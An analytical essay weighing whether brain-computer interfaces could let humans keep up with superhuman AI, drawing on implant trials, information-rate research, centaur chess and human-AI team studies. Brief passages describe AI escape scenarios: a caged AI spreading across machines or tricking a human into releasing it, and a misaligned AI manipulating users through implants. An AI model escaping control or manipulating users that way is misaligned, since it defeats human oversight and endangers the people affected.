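Neuralink's trials mostly test whether paralyzed people can safely control a computer. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the trials run in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and one tests control of a robotic arm. The speech trial, VOICE, plans to enroll about six people, and its main measure is harm from the device or surgery over 12 months.

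In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the US. Companies run pivotal trials to support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to test the implant is not approval of it. Neuralink has not said how many people LINK will include or how long it will last. People with ALS may be eligible, so even a complete success would support sales to patients, not to healthy people.

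On October 30, 2026, Musk wrote that the output of Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", in a post reproduced in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). But Neuralink's best published speech result is about half the company's own target for conversation.

Neuralink has already connected an implant to AI. CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that one VOICE participant used his implant to give orders to Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI, and that Grok can then carry out tasks on a computer. He also phoned his wife, who heard a synthetic voice made from his brain signals. Neuralink has published no figures on how accurately or reliably the Grok link works.

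This system literally joins a brain to an AI, and it will be very useful to a man who cannot speak or type. But the implant only replaces his keyboard. Grok receives his instruction in words, as it would from anyone else, and its reasoning stays in the computer. A healthy person with a phone has at least as close a connection to the same AI.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is based on the view that electrodes will not lead to bonding. Co-founder Alex Blania told Core Memory that the founders had talked to every kind of scientist they could and concluded that "nothing right now is actually on the path". The company came out of secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

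Merge argues that electrodes detect only the neurons next to them, and that pushing them deeper risks damage and scarring. The company plans to use ultrasound instead, which can travel many centimeters into the brain. Its co-founder Sumner Norman says the resolution is a hundred microns, but a cube of cortex that wide contains dozens of neurons. Merge therefore wants to give neurons proteins that would make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound. Ultrasound can also change neurons' activity, so the same approach might eventually write to the brain as well as read from it.

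Merge Labs' technology is so far only intended to be noninvasive, although Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, describes it as noninvasive. Core Memory expects that an early device might sit on the membrane around the brain, which would require opening the skull, and that gene therapy would deliver the proteins. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose large enough for an adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

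Blania, one of the founders, said the work "will probably take many years", and the company will begin with medical trials, as Neuralink did. Norman argues that restoring a lost ability and adding a new one "live on a continuum", so devices that restore abilities will eventually add them. This seems reasonable for the hardware, since an electrode or a protein works the same way in any brain. But a speech decoder works because researchers know what sentence the patient is trying to say and can train the decoder on it. Nobody has a comparable way to check a machine's contribution to a thought the person has never had.

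### The pace of AI

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI can complete half the time. That time was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in early 2026. This is an increase of more than 250 times in about three years. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks, most of which involve software, where AI is unusually strong.

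In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from AI Futures, a forecasting group, uses a slower estimate of four to four and a half months. At that pace, the 16 hours would become about 2,000 hours, or a working year, in the second half of 2028. An AI that could do a year's work unaided would not necessarily be superhuman, and the trend could slow before then.

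Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In July 2026, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

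Words per minute and task lengths are not comparable, so a more useful question is when enough people could have an implant. The number of people with Neuralink implants rose from 12 to about 30 in 14 months, doubling roughly every 11 months. At that rate, it would reach a million, still only about one in 8,000 people worldwide, in about 2040. This estimate is crude because a company can expand quickly once a regulator lets it sell, but it is also generous because it counts an implant that controls a cursor as if it were one that helps people think.

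Premise 4, that enough people can bond before the losses become permanent, therefore looks weak if superhuman AI arrives around 2030 and quite plausible if it arrives around 2050. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, engineers have more than 20 years. Advocates of bonding usually consider it urgent because they expect superhuman AI much sooner, but an earlier arrival would also make bonding less likely to be ready in time.

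### McConaghy's plan to speed up the interfaces

Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who works on AI and blockchains, accepts the short timelines and wants to speed up the interfaces to match, a plan he calls "bci/acc" (brain-computer interface accelerationism). In The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, he discusses his estimate that superintelligence is three to ten years away and compares people's position to that of ants, whose opinions humans don't consult.

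He argues for bonding by rejecting the alternatives. Slowing AI down would leave the underlying problem unsolved, and it would work only if everyone took part, because a single defector could dominate the rest. A caged AI would be clever enough to spread itself across many machines or trick a gullible human into releasing it. Giving everyone a powerful AI might keep the AIs in balance, but it would not stop them from overtaking people. He doubts that anyone can align an AI a thousand times smarter than its makers. He concludes that humans need a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware on which a human mind could match an AI.

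McConaghy's plan, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, begins with products people can already buy, such as smart glasses with cameras and subtitles, eye tracking, and headphones meant to help with focus. With these, a person could send a message without speaking, or call up moments from a recording of her day on her glasses. He calls the second idea "perfect memory", though the recording would be outside her brain and she would watch it like any other video. Once people relied on such products, he expects them to want faster ones and to accept implants, or optogenetics, which uses light to read and control neurons. Each generation would carry more information, and the silicon part of the person would grow until it did most of the thinking and, eventually, the biological part was gone.

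The early steps are realistic, and they give companies a reason to invest before anyone needs surgery. The move from glasses to implants is doubtful. McConaghy objects to slowing AI on the grounds that nothing can hold it back, but companies developing implants must find volunteers, operate on them and wait to see whether they come to harm, which takes time. He expects governments to relax the rules out of fear of AI, or smaller countries to allow implants first. Either might happen, but until implants improve, healthy people would still have to choose brain surgery for a device that does little more than their glasses.

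His deadline makes this harder, because consumer demand, new laws and several generations of hardware would all have to come within three to ten years. If his plan also persuaded people that slowing AI was pointless, it would lose some of the time it needs. Buterin's version is more consistent because he presents interfaces as something worth working on during a delay.

### If bonding comes first

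If implants let people think noticeably better several years before superhuman AI exists, bonded researchers might find flaws in an AI's reasoning that nobody else would notice, or solve parts of the alignment problem that unaided people have failed to solve. Companies might also build their most powerful systems as extensions of a person from the start, because customers with implants would want that. Some people would then already be bonded to machines when superhuman AI arrived, and people could still influence what that AI was like.

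Giving implants to a few hundred researchers in the right jobs could make a difference, and would be much easier than protecting everyone. But these researchers would probably work for the companies and governments that build AI. Vinge's worry about a sinister elite would apply to them from the start, and everyone else would be relying on their goodwill.

Better thinking would also speed up AI research. An engineer who understands a neural network well enough to find its flaws can use the same understanding to make it more capable. Bonding first would help only if the bonded people used their new ability more to make AI safe than to make it powerful, which the implant would not guarantee.

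### If superhuman AI comes first

Suppose superhuman AI arrives in 2032, when implants can restore speech and perhaps some sight. The AI could probably design a far better interface than people could. It might work out how to get Merge's proteins into every part of the brain, or find a method no one has thought of. On this view, it doesn't matter that interfaces lag behind AI, because the AI will develop them the rest of the way.

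But the AI would not need the interface for itself, so whether people got one would depend on the goals of the AI or of the people who controlled it. The user would also have to let the AI write to her brain through a device whose design she could not check. If the AI were misaligned, it would then have a more direct way to influence her than any chatbot has.

If superintelligent AI comes before the implants, bonding cannot solve alignment, because someone has to solve alignment before it is safe to accept an implant. And if the AI is already aligned, people without implants are safe from it too. Buterin's argument then loses most of its force, since he wanted human superintelligence instead of superintelligent AI, which would already exist. Sutskever's argument still holds, because he wanted people to keep taking part in their own affairs even if the AIs cared about them. That is a good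 reason to want an implant from an aligned AI, but the implant would not protect people from a misaligned one.

Advocates might hope that an AI that is excellent at biology but still under human control will design the interface before a more powerful system exists. OpenAI expects AI to speed up Merge's work in bioengineering and neuroscience, so a mild version of this has begun. But better design would not shorten every step, because a trial in which researchers monitor patients for harm over 12 months would still take 12 months. The same AI would also speed up AI research, where an experiment can finish overnight and researchers don't have to wait for patients to recover from surgery.

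## Would a faster connection make a person much more capable?

A faster connection would help people who cannot speak or move, and it would save everyone else some time and effort, but it probably would not make a healthy person think much better. Deliberate thought seems to run at roughly the pace of conversation, and people can already converse with machines. Many advocates believe that the current connection is what holds people back. Pugnet (2026) argues in *Phase Lock* that keyboards, screens and clicks are inadequate for steering AI, and that implants would provide a faster connection. Musk's case for Neuralink rests on the same claim.

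If they are right, people should have a great deal to say that they cannot get out in time. Mental tasks that involve no typing or talking should also go much faster than tasks that do.

### Measuring the connection

Engineers rate a device that lets a user pick from a set of options, such as a keyboard controlled by brain signals, by its information rate in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The standard formula is:

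bits per selection = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of options and P is the probability that the device selects the one the user meant. Each selection carries log₂ N bits if the device makes no errors, and the rest of the formula subtracts the information lost to errors.

For a 40-key keyboard that gets 95 percent of selections right, the formula gives 5.32 − 0.07 − 0.48, or about 4.8 bits per selection. At one selection per second, the information rate is about 4.8 bits per second. A device that picked keys at random would have a P of 1/40 and would correctly score zero.

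The formula holds only if the user is equally likely to want any key and a mistake is equally likely to land on any wrong key. English doesn't meet the first condition, because a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit per character. Someone typing English on this keyboard therefore conveys about one bit per second, although the keyboard could carry almost five times as much.

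Published scores are hard to compare for other reasons too. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* uses a formula that subtracts failed trials from successful ones. At 95 percent accuracy it gives nearly the same result as the standard formula, but a 40-key device that is wrong half the time would score zero with it and 1.7 bits per selection with the standard one. Scores also depend on the task. Neuralink says that an able-bodied person with a mouse scores 8 to 10 bits per second, but mouse users scored 4.8 to 6.4 in the pointing tests of *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

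### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second. The two Caltech neuroscientists reviewed about a century of published measurements and ran no new experiments, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. For each task, they asked how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that affected the result. When someone types, for example, pressing a key harder adds no information because it does not change the text.

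An expert typist manages 120 words per minute. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. The limit might be slow fingers, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and then solved the cube in about seven seconds. Studying the cube took him nearly as long as turning it, which suggests that his hands were not the main limit.

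| Activity | Bits per second, from Zheng and Meister |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English, expert | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft, professional | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
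| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

These rates differ by up to a factor of ten, so 10 bits per second is only a rough figure. Some of the difference comes from how the bits are counted. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech measures the information in its sounds, whereas counting one bit per character gives only 13 bits per second for a narrator reading 160 words per minute. But even the highest rate in the table is just five times the typist's, and advocates of bonding hope for much more. Buterin, for instance, worried about AIs that think a thousand times faster than people.

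The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. Each cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the roughly six million cones in one eye can together transmit 1.6 billion. The optic nerve passes on at most 100 million bits per second. The brain reduces this to the 10 or so bits per second that determine what a typist does next, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody can explain a reduction of this size. Part of the reason is that the eye processes the whole image at once, while deliberate thought seems to handle one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

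Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead of an implant. They call the feeling of having far more to say than one can express "the Musk illusion." Because a person could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, she feels as though she could think them all at once.

Implants could still do a lot for patients who have lost their speech. By the same method of counting, Casey Harrell's 56 words per minute is a little under 5 bits per second, and Neuralink's target of 140 is about 12. Speech implants can therefore become two or three times faster before they match the pace of healthy speakers.

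### The critics

The best-known objection is that Zheng and Meister left out movement. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argued in a published comment that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of the body. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarizes them as saying that this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate," but he found Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

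Paradromics, a company that sells high-capacity implants, makes a similar objection in *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs*. It calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and change ten times a second. This probably overestimates how much the brain decides, because joints do not move independently. When someone walks, their hips, knees and ankles follow a pattern that a few numbers can describe. Fast movement may also have its own bottlenecks, as Moulton, Rudie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Capacity Limits Lead to Information Bottlenecks in Ongoing Rapid Motor Behaviors*.

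Another objection is that the rate is not fixed. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) separated what people could predict in a tracking task from the surprises they had to correct for, and found that people used more information for corrections when the task was harder. People may therefore often work below their limit, though the study does not show how high that limit is. The limit could also be lower than 10 bits per second for some kinds of thinking. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated the capacity of cognitive control, which selects what the mind attends to, at 3 to 4 bits per second.

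If the critics are right about movement, high-capacity implants would be valuable for controlling a robotic hand or an exoskeleton. Zheng and Meister think a few spoken words would be enough, because the robot could work out the rest. That seems plausible for fetching a beer but much less so for playing the violin. The disagreement matters more to paralyzed people than to the argument for bonding, which depends on faster deliberate thought.

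Researchers have measured only behavior, so a faster stream of thought that never shows up in behavior could still exist. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) treats this as an open empirical question but gives a reason for doubt. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, yet their main rhythms kept similar frequencies. One explanation is that muscle works at about the same speed in all mammals, and the brain has to match its timing to the muscles it controls. If so, a brain that formed intentions hundreds of times faster would need different timing throughout, which extra electrodes would not provide.

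The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get around the limit, but he also said that nobody really knows why it exists. Meister says almost nothing is known about why people cannot run a thousand thoughts in parallel. Someone may one day find a way to remove the limit, but for now engineers have no idea what a device would have to do to remove it.

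### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), ten years before Zheng and Meister. The eyes already deliver data to the brain very quickly, so he thought the limit was how fast the brain could make sense of it. A medical student can see every word on a page of biochemistry in ten seconds and then need an hour to understand it, so an implant that delivered the page faster might save her only the ten seconds.

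This objection is about input, whereas Musk complains mostly about output. But input matters at least as much as output for bonding machines to brains, and Sutskever's proposal depends entirely on it.

Output has a similar problem. Jiang distinguishes between the number of signals a device can record, the number of brain states software can identify from them, and the amount a person can choose and confirm. Paradromics (2026) reports more than 200 bits per second on its own benchmark, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This figure measures how quickly and accurately the equipment decodes signals, so it doesn't show that a person could decide what to say at that rate.

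A better decoder might pick up more than the user wants to say. Jiang explains that a word can be active in the brain because the user is reading it silently, or because she considered saying it and decided not to. If the device sent out every word it found, her output would go up, but much of it would be things she had decided not to say. If it waited for her to approve each phrase, it would again be limited to her speed.

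### The format problem

Even if a brain could take in data much faster, the data would have to arrive in a form that that particular brain could use. Two computers can exchange a file because their makers agreed on a format, but each brain develops its own way of storing what it knows, which was another of Bostrom's objections.

Even simple words mean different things to different people. Xie and Alanwar describe research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared their meaning. Brains also differ physically from person to person. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, notes that memory addresses are interchangeable in an ordinary computer but not in a brain, where each location both stores and processes information. A pattern of activity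 copied from one brain to another might therefore have a different meaning in the second brain, or no meaning at all.

Scientists have not settled what a lasting memory is made of. The usual answer is that learning strengthens the connections between neurons. One of the difficulties Cook lists for this view is that memories can last a lifetime, but every two weeks the hippocampus replaces most of its dendritic spines, the tiny structures where many of these connections form.

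To write a fact into someone's brain, such as that grapefruit makes a certain drug dangerous, a device would have to find her ideas of grapefruit and the drug, then link them without disturbing anything else. A speaker can do this with a sentence, without knowing where either idea is stored, because the listener's brain finds and links them, which takes some time. She would still have to do that work if a device delivered sentences faster, and the device would need a detailed map of her memory to do it for her.

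Skills are harder still to copy because they also depend on the body. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands and muscles, her sense of touch and the way she corrects mistakes. Stimulation might help her learn faster, but she would still have to practice.

Still, brains have some things in common. In work that Xie and Alanwar review, speakers of English, Chinese and French who heard the same story showed activity in a common conceptual space. Software might therefore start with a rough map drawn from many people and adapt it to one. Experimenters have also implanted simple memories, such as a mouse's fear of a particular place, in animals without training them. This shows that writing a memory is possible in principle, but a working knowledge of tax law is far more complex than the memories implanted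 so far.

The brain might also solve the problem by learning the machine's format. Kennedy (2014), in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the "moment of singularity"*, describes monkeys that received artificial sensations through electrodes in the cortex. They could not interpret the signals at first, but later used them as a new sense and learned further tasks faster. Blind people have similarly learned to see, in a limited way, with a device that projected a camera's image onto the skin of their backs.

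This plasticity is probably the best answer to the format problem, but it does not remove the speed limit. Writing, for example, is an artificial format that people take several years to learn, and learning it changes the visual cortex, even in adults. A fluent reader still takes in only 28 to 45 bits per second, and understands less if she goes faster. Kennedy himself suspected that most knowledge would stay in attached computers, where people might look it up much as they now use a search engine.

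### What a better connection could do

A person would save time and effort if she could send instructions to an AI without typing or speaking them. *Leverage Laws* (2026) offers a simple estimate of how long an exchange takes: the amount of information sent divided by the sending rate, plus the amount received divided by the receiving rate. Suppose a lawyer dictates 1,200 bits of instructions at 20 bits per second, which takes one minute, and reads a 9,000-bit reply at 30 bits per second, which takes five. An implant that sent her instructions instantly would cut the total from six minutes to five, not counting the time she spends thinking.

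A shorter delay matters more when the message is small and urgent. "Stop" is only one bit, but sending it a quarter of a second sooner could prevent an injury when someone is guiding a robotic arm near another person. Decoders can sometimes detect a movement while the brain is still preparing it, so an implant could plausibly send the command before a hand could.

Decoders are also likely to improve a lot as companies train them on far more recordings, and better electrodes should help too. Rice University's *‘Rhythm beats volume’* reports that brain signals look steadier when researchers record their timing to the millisecond than when they count how often neurons fire over several seconds. Decoders might need less recalibration if the signals are steadier. If the software predicts well, a user could also approve a whole phrase instead of choosing each word, though more of the sentence would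 then come from the software.

Kurzweil has estimated that millions to tens of millions of connections would be enough to join the brain to a computer, far fewer than the brain's tens of billions of neurons. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, so ten million connections might carry 100 million bits per second, about the capacity of one optic nerve. If the connections only delivered data, Bostrom could object that people already receive that much through each eye and still take an hour to understand a page of biochemistry.

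But Kurzweil wants the machine to work as additional cortex and do some of the thinking itself. The evidence on human speed limits doesn't rule this out, because the machine would do its part of the thinking at its own speed. The architect with an exocortex needs only one bit to learn that a beam will fail, however long the calculation behind it. She could get that bit from an earpiece too, so to be worth having, the implant would have to offer her more than the conclusion. If she also wanted to understand why the beam will fail, she would have to follow the reasoning at her own brain's usual pace.

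## Could a person joined to an AI keep up with an AI alone?

A person joined to an AI usually does better than a person without one, but she probably can't keep up with the same AI working alone once it is clearly better at the task than she is. She might come close if she contributes very little, such as a goal at the start, but she would hardly need an implant for that.

The evidence comes from existing joined systems, in which a person and an AI communicate through screens, keyboards and speech. An implant could speed up that exchange, but it would not by itself improve the person's answers or help her tell when to trust the AI's. Existing systems are therefore a reasonable test of premise 5, that a joined system can keep up with an AI working alone.

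*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of recent chess research, distinguishes better human performance from synergy, where the pair beats both the person and the machine. Premise 5 needs the pair to come close to matching the machine, which is slightly less than synergy.

### Mixed chess teams

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, proposed a year later that people and computers should play as partners. He and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each with the help of a chess program. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explains that the machine had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games prove little, but they suggest that giving two people the same machine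 can shrink the difference between them.

In 2005, Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and computers, often called centaurs, dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, could not match a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament. They beat grandmasters because they were better at directing their chess engines to examine positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong computer.

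Mixed teams won most of the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, although engines were already stronger than any human. This is the best historical evidence for premise 5, because it shows that the weaker partner can still improve the team.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used simulations to study how a human and an AI could work together at chess. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong human amateur, with Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose which move to play. Each team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

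When the partners were about equally strong, the team did better than either did alone. Maia averaged 0.40 points per game alone and Leela 0.35, but together they averaged 0.54 under a manager that had learned from experience which partner to trust in which positions. Under a manager that was a far stronger chess player than either partner, they averaged only about 0.50. Knowing the partners' strengths was apparently more useful than knowing chess, which fits the amateurs' victory in 2005.

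The advantage shrank as Shoresh and Loewenstein made Leela stronger. In the two most unequal teams, neither kind of manager did better than Leela alone. The researchers also tested an "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue after each move, and it still found gains in very unequal teams, mostly by using the weaker partner's move on rare, important occasions. The weaker partner could therefore still help, but neither kind of manager could identify when. The oracle's results exaggerate what a team could achieve, because it used the opponent's future replies, which no real player can know.

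Real tournaments had similar results. In 2017 an engine playing alone won a freestyle event, and the best mixed team came third. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess within a day and beat a leading engine. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to mixed chess teams. He inferred this from AlphaZero's strength, not from a match against a mixed team. Kasparov still believed that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best machines.

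Chess engines have since moved far ahead of people. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts engines at about 3,600 on the Elo scale and the best humans at around 2,850. Elo predicts results from differences in rating, and a gap of 750 points implies that the human would score a little over one point in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other. Friedel also cites an expert who thought that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games. If so, engines have more than an advantage in speed, since a person could not catch up just by thinking for longer.

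Correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move, still allows engines. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. In the 32nd, when all the top players used engines, only the last-place finisher won or lost more than two games, according to a commenter in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. Every game was between people, so the many draws don't directly compare a person with an engine to an engine alone, but they suggest that a person can rarely find anything the opponent's engine has missed.

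### Human-AI pairs in experiments

Chess is only one task, and a very orderly one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, which gave them 370 comparisons. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. (A standard deviation measures how widely results vary around their average.)

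The result depended strongly on which partner was better. When the person was better, the pair beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One team of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks, and their results show the contrast clearly:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
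| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews will often overrule the AI when it is right. This counts against premise 5, because superhuman AI would put people in the same position in nearly all intellectual work.

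The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose from a fixed set of options. They did better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, though the average gain over the better partner was small enough to be due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers did a second review, of experiments with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35. The shortfall has therefore persisted with newer AI, but the margins of error of the two estimates overlap, so the larger figure doesn't show that pairs have got worse.

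Only 171 of the new review's 1,955 comparisons include a test of the AI alone, and those experiments may not be typical. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The review also leaves out work that has not passed peer review, probably including many tests of the newest models.

It does offer some encouragement, because pairs did better relative to both people alone and the better partner when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, since a person who does her own part has fewer chances to overrule a machine that is right. The finding also suggests that a good joined system may depend more on how the partners divide the work than on how closely they are connected.

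### Reviewing code that AI writes

Experiments usually last about an hour, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before the company accepts them.

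The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month to 44, and by the end AI had written roughly nine out of ten of them. The total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to check.

The company coped mainly by having software do more of the checking. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which human reviewers left written comments also fell, from 39 to 21 percent, while about half of all changes got a human approval with no comment.

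He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. This is some evidence that much of the human checking was unnecessary, but the measures would miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The study also does not show that AI alone would have done better, since people still chose what to build.

It does show how output changes when the AI speeds up and the human doesn't. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending per developer on its main AI coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending is a crude measure of how much work the AI did, and the changes in each pull request also became larger. Still, much more AI use produced only modestly more output, at a company that had set no limit on its AI budget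 and was unusually keen to make the technology work.

### The human as the slow step

One participant in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of how developers use AI, described drafting a 90-page document in 20 minutes. Finishing it, including review, took two days instead of two weeks. If those were eight-hour days, drafting took about 2 percent of that time. An AI that drafted the document instantly would have saved only another 20 minutes.

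Computer engineers use a formula known as Amdahl's law for problems like this. Adapted to a joined system, it is:

speed-up = 1 / (h/b + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the original work that the person still does, b is how many times faster the interface lets her do it, and k is how many times faster the machine does the rest than a person would.

Suppose the machine is 1,000 times faster than a person, as in Buterin's example, and the person keeps 5 percent of the work. With an ordinary interface, b is 1 and the pair works about 20 times as fast as an unaided person. If an implant makes her share ten times faster, the pair works about 168 times as fast. The machine alone would be 1,000 times as fast. To get close to that, the person has to do much less:

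| Person's share of the work | Pair's speed-up, b = 1 | Pair's speed-up, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 168 |
| 1% | 91 | 503 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 910 |

The implant makes a big difference here, so advocates of bonding are right that a slow connection can hold the pair back. But 10 is a high estimate for b, because an implant probably wouldn't speed up her thinking as much as her typing. If half of her 5 percent is thinking that no interface can speed up, the pair's speed-up drops from 168 to about 35.

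The gap also grows as machines improve. If the machine becomes 2,000 times faster than a person, the pair with the implant goes from 168 to 183, a gain of 9 percent, while the machine alone doubles its speed. Having the person and the machine work on different jobs at the same time would help only a little, because the person's share already takes up most of the time. Even perfect overlap would raise 168 only to 200.

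The formula measures speed but not quality. A machine working alone might design a bridge in a minute and get it wrong, in which case it would be well worth waiting a day for an engineer to find the mistake. The formula also treats the person's share of the work as fixed, but the software company reduced it by letting AI review more of the code. Companies can always go faster this way, but each time they do, the person does less of the joined system's work.

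### Cyborg horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think trying to keep pace with it is hopeless. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built in 1908 to compete with Ford's Model T. They say a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before cars, or at about the same time, even with a head start of two to 20 years.

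They argue that a car is easier to improve than a cyborg horse, because the car's designers can change any part of it while the horse's designers have to work around an animal. An implant likewise has to suit a brain that nobody designed and that scientists only partly understand. Wiblin's comparison to a plane built around a bird is about a different problem, that the animal would slow down the finished machine. Even without that problem, the cyborg horse might be developed too late to compete with cars.

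Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a successful interface would let people keep up with AI. A person might learn to control ten computers with her mind, but an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster. They add that research on interfaces could help AI development. If scientists began to work out how the brain stores thoughts and experiences, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before anyone had built a useful implant.

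They nevertheless want people to enhance human intelligence, because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger. They object to treating enhancement as a substitute for halting AI research. This position is more consistent than it may seem, because researchers somewhat smarter than today's could be very useful if AI development had stopped, even though they would be no match for a superhuman AI.

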